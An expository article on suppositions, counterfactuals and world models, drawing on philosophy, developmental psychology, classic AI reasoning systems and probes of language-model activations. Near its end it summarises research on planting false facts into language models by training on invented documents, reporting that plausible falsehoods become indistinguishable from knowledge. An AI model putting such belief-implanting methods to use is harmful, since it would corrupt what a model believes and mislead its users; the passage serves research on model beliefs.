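# What-if hypotheses and counterfactual simulation in an agent's world model

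## What a what-if hypothesis is and how it differs from a belief

A what-if hypothesis is a state of affairs that someone reasons about without taking it to be real. People form such hypotheses when they plan a journey or look for the cause of an accident, and a machine that chooses its actions by their consequences has to form them too. Philosophers call them suppositions and study the conditionals that express them ("if A were so, B would be so"). Psychologists study them as mental simulation, and artificial intelligence researchers mostly encounter them in planning. Researchers in all three fields face the puzzle of how a mind can use something it does not believe without coming to believe it.

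An agent (a person or a machine that acts in pursuit of goals) is looking at a glass of milk near the edge of a kitchen table. It believes that the glass is two centimetres from the edge. It treats this belief as a description of reality, acts on it directly, and gives it up if a closer look shows that the glass is farther in. The agent may also predict that the cat now walking along the table will knock the glass off. A prediction is a belief about something the agent cannot observe yet. The agent can also ask what would happen if the glass stood in the middle of the table. This is a supposition, and seeing the glass still at the edge does not refute it, though it would refute a belief that the glass was in the middle. Finally, the agent has the goal that the milk stay in the glass. Observation does not refute a goal either. If the milk spills, the goal is unmet rather than false, and the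 remedy is to change the world rather than the agent's beliefs.

An agent may believe, expect, suppose or want the glass to be in the middle of the table, with the same mental picture in every detail, so the difference has to lie in how the agent uses that content. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen draws a distinction to this effect, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagination. In attitude imagining, a person regards a proposition as fictional rather than believing it. In imagistic imagining, a person forms mental images. Someone who remembers where the glass stood pictures something she believes, while someone who supposes that milk costs twice as much may picture nothing at all. Vividness is therefore a poor guide to what an agent takes to be real.

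### Subjunctive and counterfactual

The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for a benevolent AI, defines a "subjunctive" as a what-if scenario, something imagined that "isn't supposed to describe present or past reality". One example is the question of what would happen if you were to drop a glass of milk. A "counterfactual" is a subjunctive that is deliberately contrary to reality, such as "What if I hadn't dropped that glass of milk?" The first question is not counterfactual, because you may still drop the glass.

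A what-if hypothesis deliberately departs from what the agent believes, whether or not that belief is true. An agent that wrongly thinks the glass is intact has a false belief and is not entertaining a counterfactual. If an agent wrongly thinks it broke the glass and wonders what would have happened otherwise, it is entertaining a counterfactual, even though what it imagines is true. The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether the speaker is entertaining a counterfactual. A doctor may say that if the patient had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he does show, in order to argue that he probably did take it.

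Yudkowsky's definition of the subjunctive adds that a sufficiently attractive what-if scenario might later turn into a plan, "and thence into reality". Suppositions are useful because they can guide action in this way. The agent can imagine the glass in the middle of the table, like the result, and move the glass there without ever believing that it was already there. But since attractiveness decides which scenario becomes a plan, the agent can also adopt a plan that attracts it because it has imagined the consequences wrongly. Yudkowsky does not discuss this risk in the glossary.

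The definition mentions only the present and the past, so read literally it also covers a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which is not a what-if. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a theory of how a general AI might be built up from senses, concepts and thoughts, distinguishes the two. It defines a prediction as an assertion that the agent has grounds for but whose subject the agent has not yet sensed. Later evidence confirms or refutes the prediction. Merely supposing that it will rain tomorrow requires no grounds, and dry weather does not show that anyone who supposed it was mistaken.

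The same paper separates predictions from goals. Suppose the cat will knock the glass over whether or not the agent calls its name. The milk spills in both imagined cases, so the agent can be more confident that it will spill. Calling and keeping quiet serve the agent's goal equally well, so it has no reason here to choose one over the other. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will probably make similar predictions, while two that are extremely good at steering through it will often head for different places, because the world they share constrains their beliefs but not their goals.

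### How one belief governs both imagining and seeing

Suppositions differ from beliefs but would be useless without them. Yudkowsky explains the connection with an imaginary AI that perceives a world of billiard balls. The AI has come to believe from experience that all red billiards are gigantic, where "red" stands for a region in the space of colours and "gigantic" for a range of sizes. If the AI really holds this belief, several things should follow.

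If the AI believes that red balls are gigantic, it has to imagine a ball as gigantic whenever it imagines the ball as red. If it doubts the belief, those doubts also apply to the imagined size. When it sees a ball that is both red and small, it has to register a violation of the belief. If it sees that a ball is red before it sees the ball's size, it has to expect the ball to be gigantic. If the ball then turns out to be small, the failed expectation also counts as a failure of the belief that produced it.

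When the AI imagines a red ball, only its own beliefs determine the ball's size, so a belief that red balls are gigantic makes the imagined ball gigantic. When the AI sees a red ball, the belief only sets an expectation, which may turn out to be wrong, because light from the ball determines the size the AI sees. The AI therefore cannot test the belief by imagining red balls. It could imagine a thousand gigantic ones and have no more evidence than when it started. If red balls in fact come in two sizes, all its scenarios with red balls will contain the same mistake, and nothing inside them will reveal it.

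Imagination can still serve as a check because, as Yudkowsky points out, "sensory" and "subjunctive" are relative terms. Imagery counts as sensory relative to any belief that does not directly control it. If the AI also believes that no gigantic ball fits into a pocket and that red balls drop into pockets all the time, it can test its beliefs by imagining a red ball rolling towards a pocket. Its original belief makes the imagined ball gigantic, so the ball has to stop at the rim, which contradicts the belief that red balls drop in. The AI has found, without looking at any real balls, that its three beliefs cannot all be true.

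The agent has not found out which of its beliefs is false. Yudkowsky advises that a mind should not "shriek in horror and collapse" at an inconsistency but should turn its attention to the beliefs involved and how well supported each one is. To find out which is false, the agent will usually have to look at some actual balls. Imagination also reveals only errors that conflict with something else the agent believes, so it can't expose a set of false beliefs that agree with each other.

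### Models of the world

The billiards AI's beliefs are connected, so a change in one part of an imagined scene affects other parts. The structure that makes this possible is usually called a world model. It is whatever an agent uses internally to predict what will happen, including what would happen if it took a particular action.

The idea is older than AI. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychology of reasoning, traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the situation described in the premises and performs mental experiments on it. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which divides reasoning into three steps. The thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates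 these back, for example by building a bridge from a design or recognising that a predicted event has happened.

Craik noted that machines already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies to produce a sum that rose and fell as the tide would. Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, so that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. Testing a model is cheaper, faster and more convenient than testing the real thing. Engineers tried out the shape of the *Queen Mary* on a small hull in a tank, and a mind can try one bridge design after another without sending a train over each. Craik hypothesised that the nervous system works like this, and that an organism gains greatly if it carries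 in its head a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions". Because the model includes its own actions, the organism can suppose that it takes one action or another and pick the best, instead of only waiting for what is coming.

Craik also explained why a model in the head can represent things that a physical model cannot. Someone who piles up bricks to test whether the whole numbers go on for ever will find that the pile falls over or the bricks run out. A nervous system only has to produce patterns of excitation, so it can represent physically impossible things as long as they are consistent. But Craik wrote that a working model is a kind of analogy, and because it differs from the thing it imitates, it is "bound somewhere to break down", either by showing properties the real process lacks or by lacking properties the real process has. He offered this as a hypothesis,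 and called the direct evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty.

Yudkowsky distinguishes four grades of what he calls binding between a model and reality, each a harder test than the last. With a sensory binding, something in the model corresponds to something outside it, as a stored number might correspond to the glass's distance from the edge. This is weak on its own, because the correspondence may exist mainly in the head of the programmer who labelled the number. With a predictive binding, the agent can use the model to forecast correctly what its senses will report next, such as the crash after the glass tips. With a decisive binding, it can predict the results of several given actions (leave the glass, push it in, pick it up) and choose the best. With a manipulative binding, it starts from the result it wants and invents actions that lead there, perhaps using a tray with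 a rim or closing the kitchen door.

An agent first needs suppositions at the decisive grade, where it chooses between actions. It can forecast by running its model forward from what it believes, but to choose, it has to run the model from the present state plus an action it has not taken, once for each option. At most one of these imagined futures comes about, so the agent can never compare the others with reality. Simulating every option also works only when there are few of them. The distance to push the glass has endless possible values, and Yudkowsky argues that in this case the agent has to work backwards from the outcome it wants.

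An agent that uses its model in this way has to meet three requirements. First, its suppositions must draw on its beliefs, or it will imagine the glass going over the edge and not falling. Second, it must not come to believe what it supposes without checking, or it will try to clean up a spill that never happened. This requirement may be called quarantine. Third, it must be able to use its conclusions, for example by moving the glass after working out that it would break. These requirements conflict, because completely separating suppositions from beliefs would ensure quarantine but prevent the agent from meeting the other two.

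After supposing something, the agent may keep the conditional but must drop the rest. "If the glass goes over the edge, there will be milk on the floor" is a belief about how glasses and floors behave, and it is a good reason to move the glass. "There is milk on the floor" must remain part of the supposition. Quarantine still allows a supposition to become a belief when evidence supports it. Someone who finds the glass broken may suppose that the cat did it, work out that there should then be milky paw prints, and find them. That evidence entitles her to believe that the cat did it. The requirements hold whatever the agent supposes, even when the subject is its own mind with half the brain shut down, as in the tests that Yudkowsky calls wisdom tournaments.

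### Being right and knowing how often one is right

A conditional derived from a model is only as accurate as the model. Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what would really happen. How well the agent knows where the error is and how large it is can matter more than the size of the error itself.

Suppose people bump into the kitchen table a hundred times, and each time an agent must decide beforehand whether to move the glass. Moving it takes one minute and prevents any spill, while mopping up a spill takes twenty. The first agent is always certain that the glass will stay put, and it is right 90 times. It never moves the glass, so it spends 200 minutes mopping. The second agent has a worse model and is in a kitchen where the glass falls more often. It also predicts that the glass will stay put, but gives this a probability of 70 per cent, and it would be right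 70 times if it left the glass alone. A 30 per cent chance of twenty minutes' mopping means six minutes of mopping on average, so it moves the glass every time and spends 100 minutes in all. The second agent spends less time despite being less accurate because it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

A calibrated probability can still leave out useful information. Perhaps the second agent's 30 failures all fall among the 50 occasions when the table is wet, and it is never wrong when the table is dry. Its 70 per cent is then correct as an average but doesn't distinguish wet tables from dry ones. An agent that knew the difference would move the glass only when the table was wet and spend 50 minutes doing so.

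It is harder to judge how far to trust a conclusion when it depends on several beliefs, as conclusions from suppositions nearly always do. Yudkowsky describes an agent that is 50 per cent confident that an object is blue and 50 per cent confident that blue objects are large. Multiplying these gives 25 per cent confidence that the object is large. But if both beliefs follow from a single third assertion, and that assertion is the only thing in doubt, they are either both true or both false, and the right figure is 50 per cent. He proposes that the agent keep track of which sources of doubt each conclusion depends on, instead of storing only a number.

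There remains the question of what an agent may infer from the fact that it believes something. Yudkowsky treats this in the 2001 glossary under the name "Bayesian binding": the extent to which your believing X licenses you to conclude that X is true. His example is a man who observes himself to say that the sky is green. If he would have said so under a blue sky too, his saying it is no evidence about the sky. In terms of probability, the observation multiplies the odds on a green sky by

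P(he says "green" | the sky is green) / P(he says "green" | the sky is blue),

and when he would say it in either case this ratio is 1, which leaves the odds where they were. A man with no stake in the colour of the sky, who would hardly call it green unless it was, has a ratio far above 1 and can take his own word for it. The billiards AI is in the first man's position whenever it imagines a red ball and finds it gigantic. Given its belief, the imagined ball would have come out gigantic whatever size real red balls are.

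## Keeping suppositions apart from beliefs

An agent that supposes something has to store the supposition while it works out what follows. For example, a child might lift a banana to her ear and say hello. She must represent the banana as a telephone, or she would not talk into it. If she stored that representation in the same form as her knowledge that bananas are yellow, she should start to expect bananas to ring and telephones to have peel. Children play such games constantly without forming these expectations.

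The psychologist Alan Leslie made this a research problem in *Pretense and Representation* (1987). He points out that children begin to pretend between about 18 and 24 months, when they are still learning what things are and confusing their concepts would do the most harm. Pretending also differs from being mistaken. Someone who jumps up because she thinks she sees a spider on the table acts as if there were a spider, but she isn't pretending. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone still sees that it is a banana, so she has two contradictory representations of the same object.

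Leslie considers what would happen if pretences and beliefs were both ordinary representations. Suppose a child has a mental symbol, CUP, linked to the sight of cups. If she pretends that a shell is a cup by linking CUP to shells in the same way, CUP comes to mean "cup or shell". Her symbols lose more of their meaning as she keeps pretending. She also can no longer pretend that a shell is a cup, because shells now count as cups. Leslie calls this representational abuse, and it can damage inference too. A child who accepted "this empty cup contains water" at face value could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it.

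Other people's pretend games can distort a child's beliefs just as much as her own. A child learns what telephones are partly by watching people talk into them. If she sees her mother talk into a banana and treats this like any other observation, she will end up, in Leslie's words, with "some funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both".

### Quotation marks in the mind

Leslie's solution is that the child copies the ordinary representation and puts the copy in quotation marks. Anyone who reports that John said "The king of France is bald" makes no claim about France, because quoted words don't refer to things and quoted sentences aren't true or false of the world. So the child can copy "this is a banana" and change the copy to "this banana is a telephone". The original is unchanged, so she still knows that she is holding fruit. Leslie calls this decoupling, because the copy no longer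 has the usual connections to perception and action.

The quoted copy must still refer to a particular object, because the child is pretending that this banana, not the one in the bowl, is a telephone. In Leslie's account, she therefore links parts of the copy to parts of her ordinary representation of the scene. She also records who is pretending, using a structure made up of an agent, a relation that Leslie writes as PRETEND, and the quoted expression. The same structure, with her mother as the agent, lets her make sense of her mother talking to the banana.

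Quoted content is useful only if an agent can draw inferences from it. A child who has pretended that an empty cup contains tea may turn it over and announce that the table is wet. She has learned from real cups that liquid pours out of an upturned container and wets whatever is underneath, and she applies that rule here. Leslie's principle is that a conclusion inferred from a representation has the same status as that representation, whether ordinary or quoted. "The table is wet" is therefore quoted too, so the child can use her ordinary rules for pretend tea without believing that the real table is wet.

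Leslie (1994) tested children on a case of this sort. Each child "filled" two toy cups with pretend tea from an empty bottle. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back beside the other, and asked the child to point to the full cup and to the empty cup. Both cups were really empty, so looking at them didn't help. All ten two-year-olds in the experiment pointed to the overturned cup as the empty one and to the other as the full one. To do that, they had to keep track of what each cup held in the game and apply what they knew about overturned cups to the pretend tea.

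The overturned cup is empty both in the game and in fact, so the child pretends something about it that she also believes. Here too, content cannot distinguish the pretense from the belief.

*On the relation between pretense and belief* (Gendler, 2003) names two things a child does in such a game, quarantining and mirroring. Quarantining means treating events in the pretence as having effects only within it, so a child who spills pretend tea does not expect the real table to be wet. Mirroring means assuming that whatever nobody has stipulated follows the pattern of the real world, so the same child does expect the table to be wet in the game. Leslie's pointing question measures only mirroring. A child whose quarantining had failed could still answer it perfectly, and the failure would show only if the child then tried to dry the real table.

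### A separate store

Leslie's quotation marks are part of the representation itself. An alternative is to leave the representation unchanged and store it separately from beliefs. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, which appeared in shortened form in 2000, the philosophers Nichols and Stich describe the mind as a set of boxes. They stress that a box stands for a group of mental states that share a pattern of causes and effects, and that it need not be a place in the brain. Most theorists already accept a belief box and a desire box. Nichols and Stich add a possible world box, which holds descriptions of how things would be if some assumption were true.

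Someone who pretends that there is a burglar in the basement puts the sentence "there is a burglar in the basement" in the possible world box. She can conclude very little from this sentence alone, so she adds everything in her belief box, including what she knows about basements, burglars and the police. Some of these beliefs contradict the premise, such as her belief that nobody else is in the house. A mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the UpDater goes through the possible world box and removes or alters whatever conflicts. She then applies her ordinary capacity for inference to what remains and concludes that she would ring the police. She ends up believing that if there were a burglar, she would ring the police. This conditional belief, together with a desire to behave roughly as she would in that case, explains why she picks up the telephone.

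People keep suppositions only roughly apart from beliefs. Nichols and Stich had ten college students act out scenes like this one. One student, playing the burglar scene with a working telephone, dialled the emergency number but made sure that the call did not go through, so she was still acting on her beliefs about the real world. Another, playing a cashier, took twenty dollars for an order of $4.85 and gave the correct change of $15.15, using ordinary arithmetic within the game. When Nichols and Stich asked whether it had ever seemed to them that they were really in a restaurant, the students all said no. This informal interview with a handful of adults illustrates quarantine but hardly measures how often it fails.

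Nichols and Stich asked the students who were pretending that a banana was a telephone whether they were also pretending that people could sometimes peel or eat a telephone. The students said no. Nichols and Stich suggest that the supposition in the box was "this is a telephone", where "this" only picks out the object. It was probably not "this banana is a telephone", because that would have brought in the belief that the object has a peel. How the agent phrases a supposition therefore affects which of its beliefs come in with it.

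Some events in the games did not follow from anything. A student playing a waiter brought a customer a Japanese sword to cut his lamb chops and then accidentally beheaded the customer's companion. Nichols and Stich attribute such events to a further mechanism, the script elaborator, and admit that they can't say how it works. They also admit that they can't say how the UpDater selects which of a person's many beliefs to change when one of them changes. This is a notorious unsolved difficulty in artificial intelligence, called the frame problem. They argue that people must solve it anyway. When Stich walked into his doctor's office and heard that President Kennedy had been killed, he had to revise many beliefs at once, and he did. On their theory, the mechanism that revises beliefs after news also works out what else would change under a supposition.

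Leslie disagrees with Nichols and Stich about what a child has to understand in order to pretend. Friedman and Leslie (2007) restate the view that pretending and recognising pretence in others both depend on a single innate concept of a mental state, PRETEND. On Nichols and Stich's account, a child can put something in the possible world box without having any concept of doing so, just as she can believe things without having the concept of belief. The developmental evidence tends to favour Nichols and Stich. The psychologist Angeline Lillard told four-year-olds about a troll named Moe, who hops up and down but does not know what a kangaroo is. Most of the children said that Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo, which suggests that they see pretending as a way of behaving rather than a state of mind. *Pretend Play as Twin Earth* (Lillard, 2001) finds that the evidence does not support the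 view that young pretenders knowingly handle mental representations. If Lillard is right, an agent can quarantine its suppositions without knowing that it is supposing.

### Tags that say where a statement holds

In *Consider the Source*, the evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000) treat supposition as one instance of something much more general, the human reliance on information that holds only in some places and at some times. A !Kung hunter who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species needs to know whether the larvae are toxic all year round, how long the poison lasts on the arrow, and whether it works on lions as well as gazelles. A useful fact becomes harmful when applied outside its limits, and inference makes the harm worse by spreading the error to further conclusions, just as one wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong.

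Cosmides and Tooby start from a mind that cannot keep suppositions apart from beliefs. It treats everything in its memory as real. It doesn't label anything as true, because it stores nothing as false, and when something changes it overwrites the old entry. They think that animal minds began this way and that ours still work like this by default. They therefore say that a mind treats a piece of information as true when it lets that information move freely and combine with anything else, and they call this architectural truth. An unmarked statement is true in this sense, so only the exceptions need a mark.

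The mark is a scope operator, which binds a statement and limits where it may go. Cosmides and Tooby write the bound statement on an indented line:

> At Nyae Nyae,
>
> > there are beetles suitable for making arrow poison.

The hunter may not use the second line without the first. "It is false that", "Clifford has claimed that" and "suppose that" work in the same way, and they can nest to any depth. Inference runs as usual within a level but not between levels, so a man sitting in his office can work out what his students will do if they believe he isn't there, without registering a contradiction.

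Cosmides and Tooby's own example is Othello. "Suppose my wife was unfaithful with Cassio" is the operator, and "then Cassio has betrayed me" is the indented line. If Othello separates the second statement from the first, he has an unwarranted belief. But the operator also specifies when he may legitimately separate them. If evidence shows that the supposition is true, he may believe everything that followed from it.

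An agent can also discharge a supposition by making it true. Suppose a hunter wants to catch a monkey in a tree. If he climbs the trunk, the monkey will escape along a branch that nearly touches the next tree, and if he comes across by the branches, it will escape down the trunk. He supposes that the branch is gone and finds that the monkey would then be trapped, so he breaks the branch before he climbs the trunk. The tree of suppositions has become a plan, and he has to act in the order in which the suppositions depend on one another.

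A mind can add or remove these marks. A hunter who never leaves the beetles' range may drop "at Nyae Nyae" without losing anything. He can also add "it appears that" to something he has always treated as fact, which lets him question it while still acting on it. This is an argument about what a mind like ours would need. Cosmides and Tooby do not report an experiment showing that minds use such marks, so their case is only as strong as the claim that no simpler arrangement would work.

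### Whether supposing is only another kind of believing

Pretending may not require any quarantine between suppositions and beliefs. Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, argues that a child needs only beliefs and desires to take part in the tea party. The experimenter starts a game in which people act as would be appropriate at a tea party, and the child wants to play. When he makes pouring movements, she infers that if he had poured tea into both cups, they would now be full, and that she should therefore act as if they were. When he turns the green cup over, she uses her knowledge that liquid runs out of upturned cups to infer that if he had poured tea into both cups and then overturned the green one, the green one would now be empty and the other full. She points accordingly. On this account, she never thinks "that cup is full", so nothing in her mind contradicts her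 belief that both are empty.

An obvious objection is that she has to get her conditionals from somewhere. Langland-Hassan replies that she can get them from her general beliefs about situations of that kind. Many philosophers assume that to find out what would happen if something were true, one represents it as true and sees what follows. He argues that nothing will follow without such general beliefs, and that anyone who has them can consult them directly. To work out what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series, a baseball fan recalls what usually happens when teams win it, notes that the Cubs are a team, and concludes that there would be a parade. He never has to entertain the thought that the Cubs have won.

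This is plausible for one step. In a longer chain, the fan has to feed one result into the next. If the Cubs won, there would be a parade; parades close streets; so if the Cubs won, some streets would close. He has to keep the words "if the Cubs won" at every step. If he drops them, he will believe that the streets are about to close. The if-clauses in Langland-Hassan's conditionals thus carry the information that Cosmides and Tooby put in a scope operator, and quarantine requires never dropping the if-clause. For the plain "if" of classical logic, the deduction theorem guarantees that a conclusion follows from one's beliefs together with a supposition exactly when the conditional "if the supposition is true, then the conclusion is true" follows from one's beliefs alone. Children could point to the same cups using either method, so the tea party cannot show which one they use.

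Langland-Hassan later extended the argument to imagination in general. *Explaining Imagination* (2020) argues that every case of imagining consists of some combination of states such as beliefs, desires, judgments and intentions. Van Leeuwen objects in *Pennywise Parsimony* that this reduction makes the theory only slightly simpler and leaves it explaining much less. A creature with beliefs can already represent things, draw inferences and act on the results. He thinks imagining adds little to this, since it uses the same capacities with their effects confined to certain settings. He also argues that the reduction can't explain why imagining something false isn't a mistake. If imagining a unicorn running around his backyard were really believing that such a thing is possible, he would be mistaken if unicorns turned out to be impossible. In *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*, Langland-Hassan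 begins his response by noting that Van Leeuwen grants that the reduction may be the more economical theory.

Van Leeuwen's example is an objection to analyzing imagining as a belief about what is possible. It is a weaker objection to analyzing imagining as a belief in a conditional, because a conditional such as "If a unicorn ran around the backyard, there would be hoofprints" can be wrong, and an agent that gets such conditionals wrong has a faulty model of the world.

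### Contexts

A programmer has to specify explicitly how a program keeps suppositions apart from beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a notation for this in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), in which ist(c, p) means that the proposition p is true in the context c. A context may be a story, a theory, a conversation or a supposition. A program can record that "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories without concluding that Holmes was a real person. Contexts are objects in McCarthy's logic, so the program can reason about them too. Every ist statement itself belongs to some outer context.

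Suppose a program asks what would happen if the glass of milk stood in the middle of the table instead of at its edge.

1. The program's ordinary context, c0, contains "the glass is at the edge", "the cat is walking along the edge" and "a cat knocks over a glass that is in its way".
2. The program creates a new context, c1, and asserts in it that the glass is in the middle.
3. Rules that McCarthy calls lifting axioms determine which facts of c0 also hold in c1. In this case everything comes in except the position of the glass.
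4. The program enters c1. It may now write p where it previously had to write ist(c1, p), and it reasons as it always does. It concludes that the cat walks past the glass.
5. The program leaves c1. From outside, the conclusion reads ist(c1, the cat walks past the glass), and the program may add to c0 the conditional that if the glass were in the middle, the cat would walk past it.

The conclusion does not become a belief, because no rule carries it out to c0 without its wrapping. Everything else depends on the lifting axioms, which somebody has to write. If they let too little into c1, the program leaves the cat out of its reasoning. If they let in the old position of the glass, c1 contains a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. McCarthy's notation shows clearly what passed between two contexts, but it does not determine what should pass.

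### Labels that record the assumptions

In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer describes a system he designed so that a program could compare many suppositions without redoing its work for each one. A truth maintenance system, or TMS, works alongside a reasoning program and records what each conclusion rests on. De Kleer's system keeps all the alternatives at once, whereas earlier systems, such as the one Jon Doyle published in 1979, kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had to revise it whenever the program tried a different assumption.

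It does so by attaching a label to every statement. The label lists the sets of assumptions, called environments, from which the statement follows. De Kleer requires four things of a label: each environment in it must be sufficient for the statement; none may lead to a contradiction; none may contain another listed environment, since the smaller one is enough; and the label must include every environment that meets these conditions. An environment that leads to a contradiction is called a "nogood".

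A program has to keep milk off the kitchen floor using a tray. Assumption A is that the tray is under the glass, where it would catch spilled milk. Assumption B is that the tray is wedged against the kitchen door to keep the cat out. From either assumption alone, the program concludes that the floor will stay dry while its owner answers the telephone. It needs both to conclude that the floor will stay dry all afternoon. The program then finds that A and B contradict each other because there is only one tray, and it records {A, B} as a nogood.

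| Statement | Derived from | Label before the contradiction | Label after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the tray is under the glass | assumed | {A} | {A} |
| B: the tray is against the door | assumed | {B} | {B} |
| The floor stays dry during the call | A alone; B alone | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| The floor stays dry all afternoon | A and B together | {A, B} | empty |

The contradiction removes only the one conclusion that needed both assumptions. The program never has to choose which assumption to give up and can keep exploring both. If it later finds that the tray is too light to hold the door, {B} also becomes a nogood. The system then deletes {B} wherever it occurs, and the conclusion that the floor is dry during the call depends only on {A}.

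To compute the label of a new conclusion, the system takes one environment from the label of each statement the conclusion depends on and merges them. It does this for every combination, then throws out the results that contain a nogood or that contain a smaller result. In the table, merging {A} with {B} gives {A, B}, which is how the statement about the afternoon got its first label.

A fact depends on no assumption, so its label contains the empty environment, and it holds under every consistent supposition. It is equivalent to Cosmides and Tooby's unmarked statement. But if the program has entered "the glass is at the edge" as a fact, supposing that the glass is in the middle immediately produces a contradiction, and the supposition becomes a nogood before anything useful has followed from it. So if the program might ever need to suppose that a belief is false, the programmer has to enter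 that belief as an assumption.

Labels can also grow very long. Twenty assumptions form 1,048,576 possible environments, and each further assumption doubles the number. Contradictions reduce this number, because a small nogood eliminates every environment that contains it. Problems with many assumptions and few contradictions are therefore the hardest for such a system.

### What each arrangement costs

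A cruder method than any of these is for the program to copy its entire model of the world, change the copy, and see what happens. An agent with a million beliefs might consider ten alternatives, each of which changes five beliefs and leads to twenty new conclusions. Ten complete copies would contain about ten million entries. Labeling shared content would add only 250 entries, although the agent would have to compute a label for each and check labels whenever it reasons. A separate store can take as much memory as a copy or nearly as little as labels. Nichols and Stich say it makes no difference whether the mind puts all its beliefs into the possible world box or lets its inferences draw on both boxes. That is true for their theory, but a computer would need far more memory to put all the beliefs into the box.

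Copies also go out of date. If the agent learns halfway through that the cat is asleep, it has to correct all ten copies or keep reasoning as if the cat were awake. If the alternatives share content, it only has to correct one entry, and the correction applies to every alternative that depends on it.

The main advantage of a copy is safety, because nothing the agent does to it can change the original. Errors arise only when the agent carries results back or loses track of which model is the original. Losing track is especially serious when the agent copies itself, as with the "shadowself" in Yudkowsky's design. With a separate store, the agent can control which entries move from the store into its beliefs. But if a supposition gets through by mistake, the agent can't identify it by examining the entry, since Nichols and Stich's suppositions are in the same code as beliefs.

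Labels can fail less obviously. De Kleer's bookkeeper records only what the reasoning program reports. If the program uses an assumption without reporting it, the conclusion's label omits that assumption, and the conclusion is treated as true in contexts where it shouldn't be. In the worst case, a supposition loses its label altogether and becomes a belief, because unmarked statements count as true. If true statements were marked instead, one that lost its mark would merely be useless. Cosmides and Tooby reject this as needless work, because nearly everything in memory would need a mark. They are right about the extra work, but a mind that marks only suppositions will turn them into beliefs whenever its bookkeeping lapses. Psychologists have measured such lapses in people.

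### Looking for a label in neural networks

The designers of a large language model train a neural network to predict text and do not build in scope operators. If the network learns to mark some content as merely supposed, it does so because the mark helped it predict text. Researchers then have to search for the mark among the network's internal activations. A pattern that differs between "the cup is full" and "suppose the cup is full" is not enough, since the sentences differ anyway. To count as a label in this section's sense, the pattern must also control what the network does with the content.

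Several groups have found that a simple classifier, or probe, can often detect from a model's activations whether the sentence the model is reading is true. The probe does this using a "truth direction" in those activations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) examines how the probe's output for a sentence changes when another sentence precedes it. The output generally shifted with the premise, as it should if the model reasons from what it has just read. Moving the premise's representation along the truth direction also moved the representation of the sentence that depended on it, so the direction plays some part in the inference. But the output often shifted in response to irrelevant text too. The probe seems to detect something closer to truth according to the present text than to belief, and the two differ when the text supposes something the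 model doesn't believe.

There is better evidence for tags that record whose belief something is. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other's knowledge. The model assigned each character, object and state a marker for its position in the order of the story, and stored the markers together. When asked what a character believed, the model used the markers to look up the right state. The researchers altered the markers and the answers changed as predicted, which is evidence that the model relied on them to answer. Linking a state to a character in this way resembles the tag "Clifford has claimed that" in Cosmides and Tooby's notation. However, the stories were short and followed a template, and the beliefs in them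 belonged to the characters, not to the model.

The way people use the system does much to keep the model's own suppositions apart from its beliefs. When a user asks the model to suppose something, the supposition exists in the text of the conversation and in the activations computed from that text. The weights, which store what the model learned in training, don't change, and the next conversation starts without the supposition. The conversation therefore acts as a rough separate store, but it protects the weights only until someone trains the model on the text.

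In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of getting a false fact into a model. They tested whether the model applied the fact to related questions, whether it kept asserting the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the fact from the model's real knowledge. Stating the fact in the prompt did not embed it deeply. After the model was trained on many invented documents that treated the fact as true, the fact often behaved like genuine knowledge and looked like it to the probes. Falsehoods that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle and distinguishable even after this training. So a network may keep something like a mark on content that clashes badly with the rest of what it has learned, but a plausible falsehood can enter the weights without any mark that it was invented.

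## What changes and what stays fixed under a supposition

An agent that keeps a supposition separate from its beliefs must still decide which beliefs to carry into it. For example, an agent might believe that no storm is coming and that its barometer is accurate, then suppose that the needle reads low, which on this instrument means a storm. Each belief is compatible with a low reading, but the two together are not, so the agent has to give up one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* describes the same difficulty with a match that nobody struck. "The room is dark" and "the room is dark only if nobody struck the match" are both true, and each is compatible with somebody having struck the match, but together they rule it out.

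If the agent gives up the assumption that there is no storm, it imagines bad weather and stays in harbour, but if it gives up the assumption that the barometer is accurate, it imagines a faulty instrument under a clear sky and sails. Each answer is right for some question, and the accounts below differ mainly in which answer they lead to.

Let the probability of a storm be 0.2. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when there is a storm and 0.1 when there is none. The four possible cases have these probabilities: a storm with a low reading (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), a storm with a high reading (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), calm weather with a low reading (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) and calm weather with a high reading (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

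### Supposing as if one had learned it

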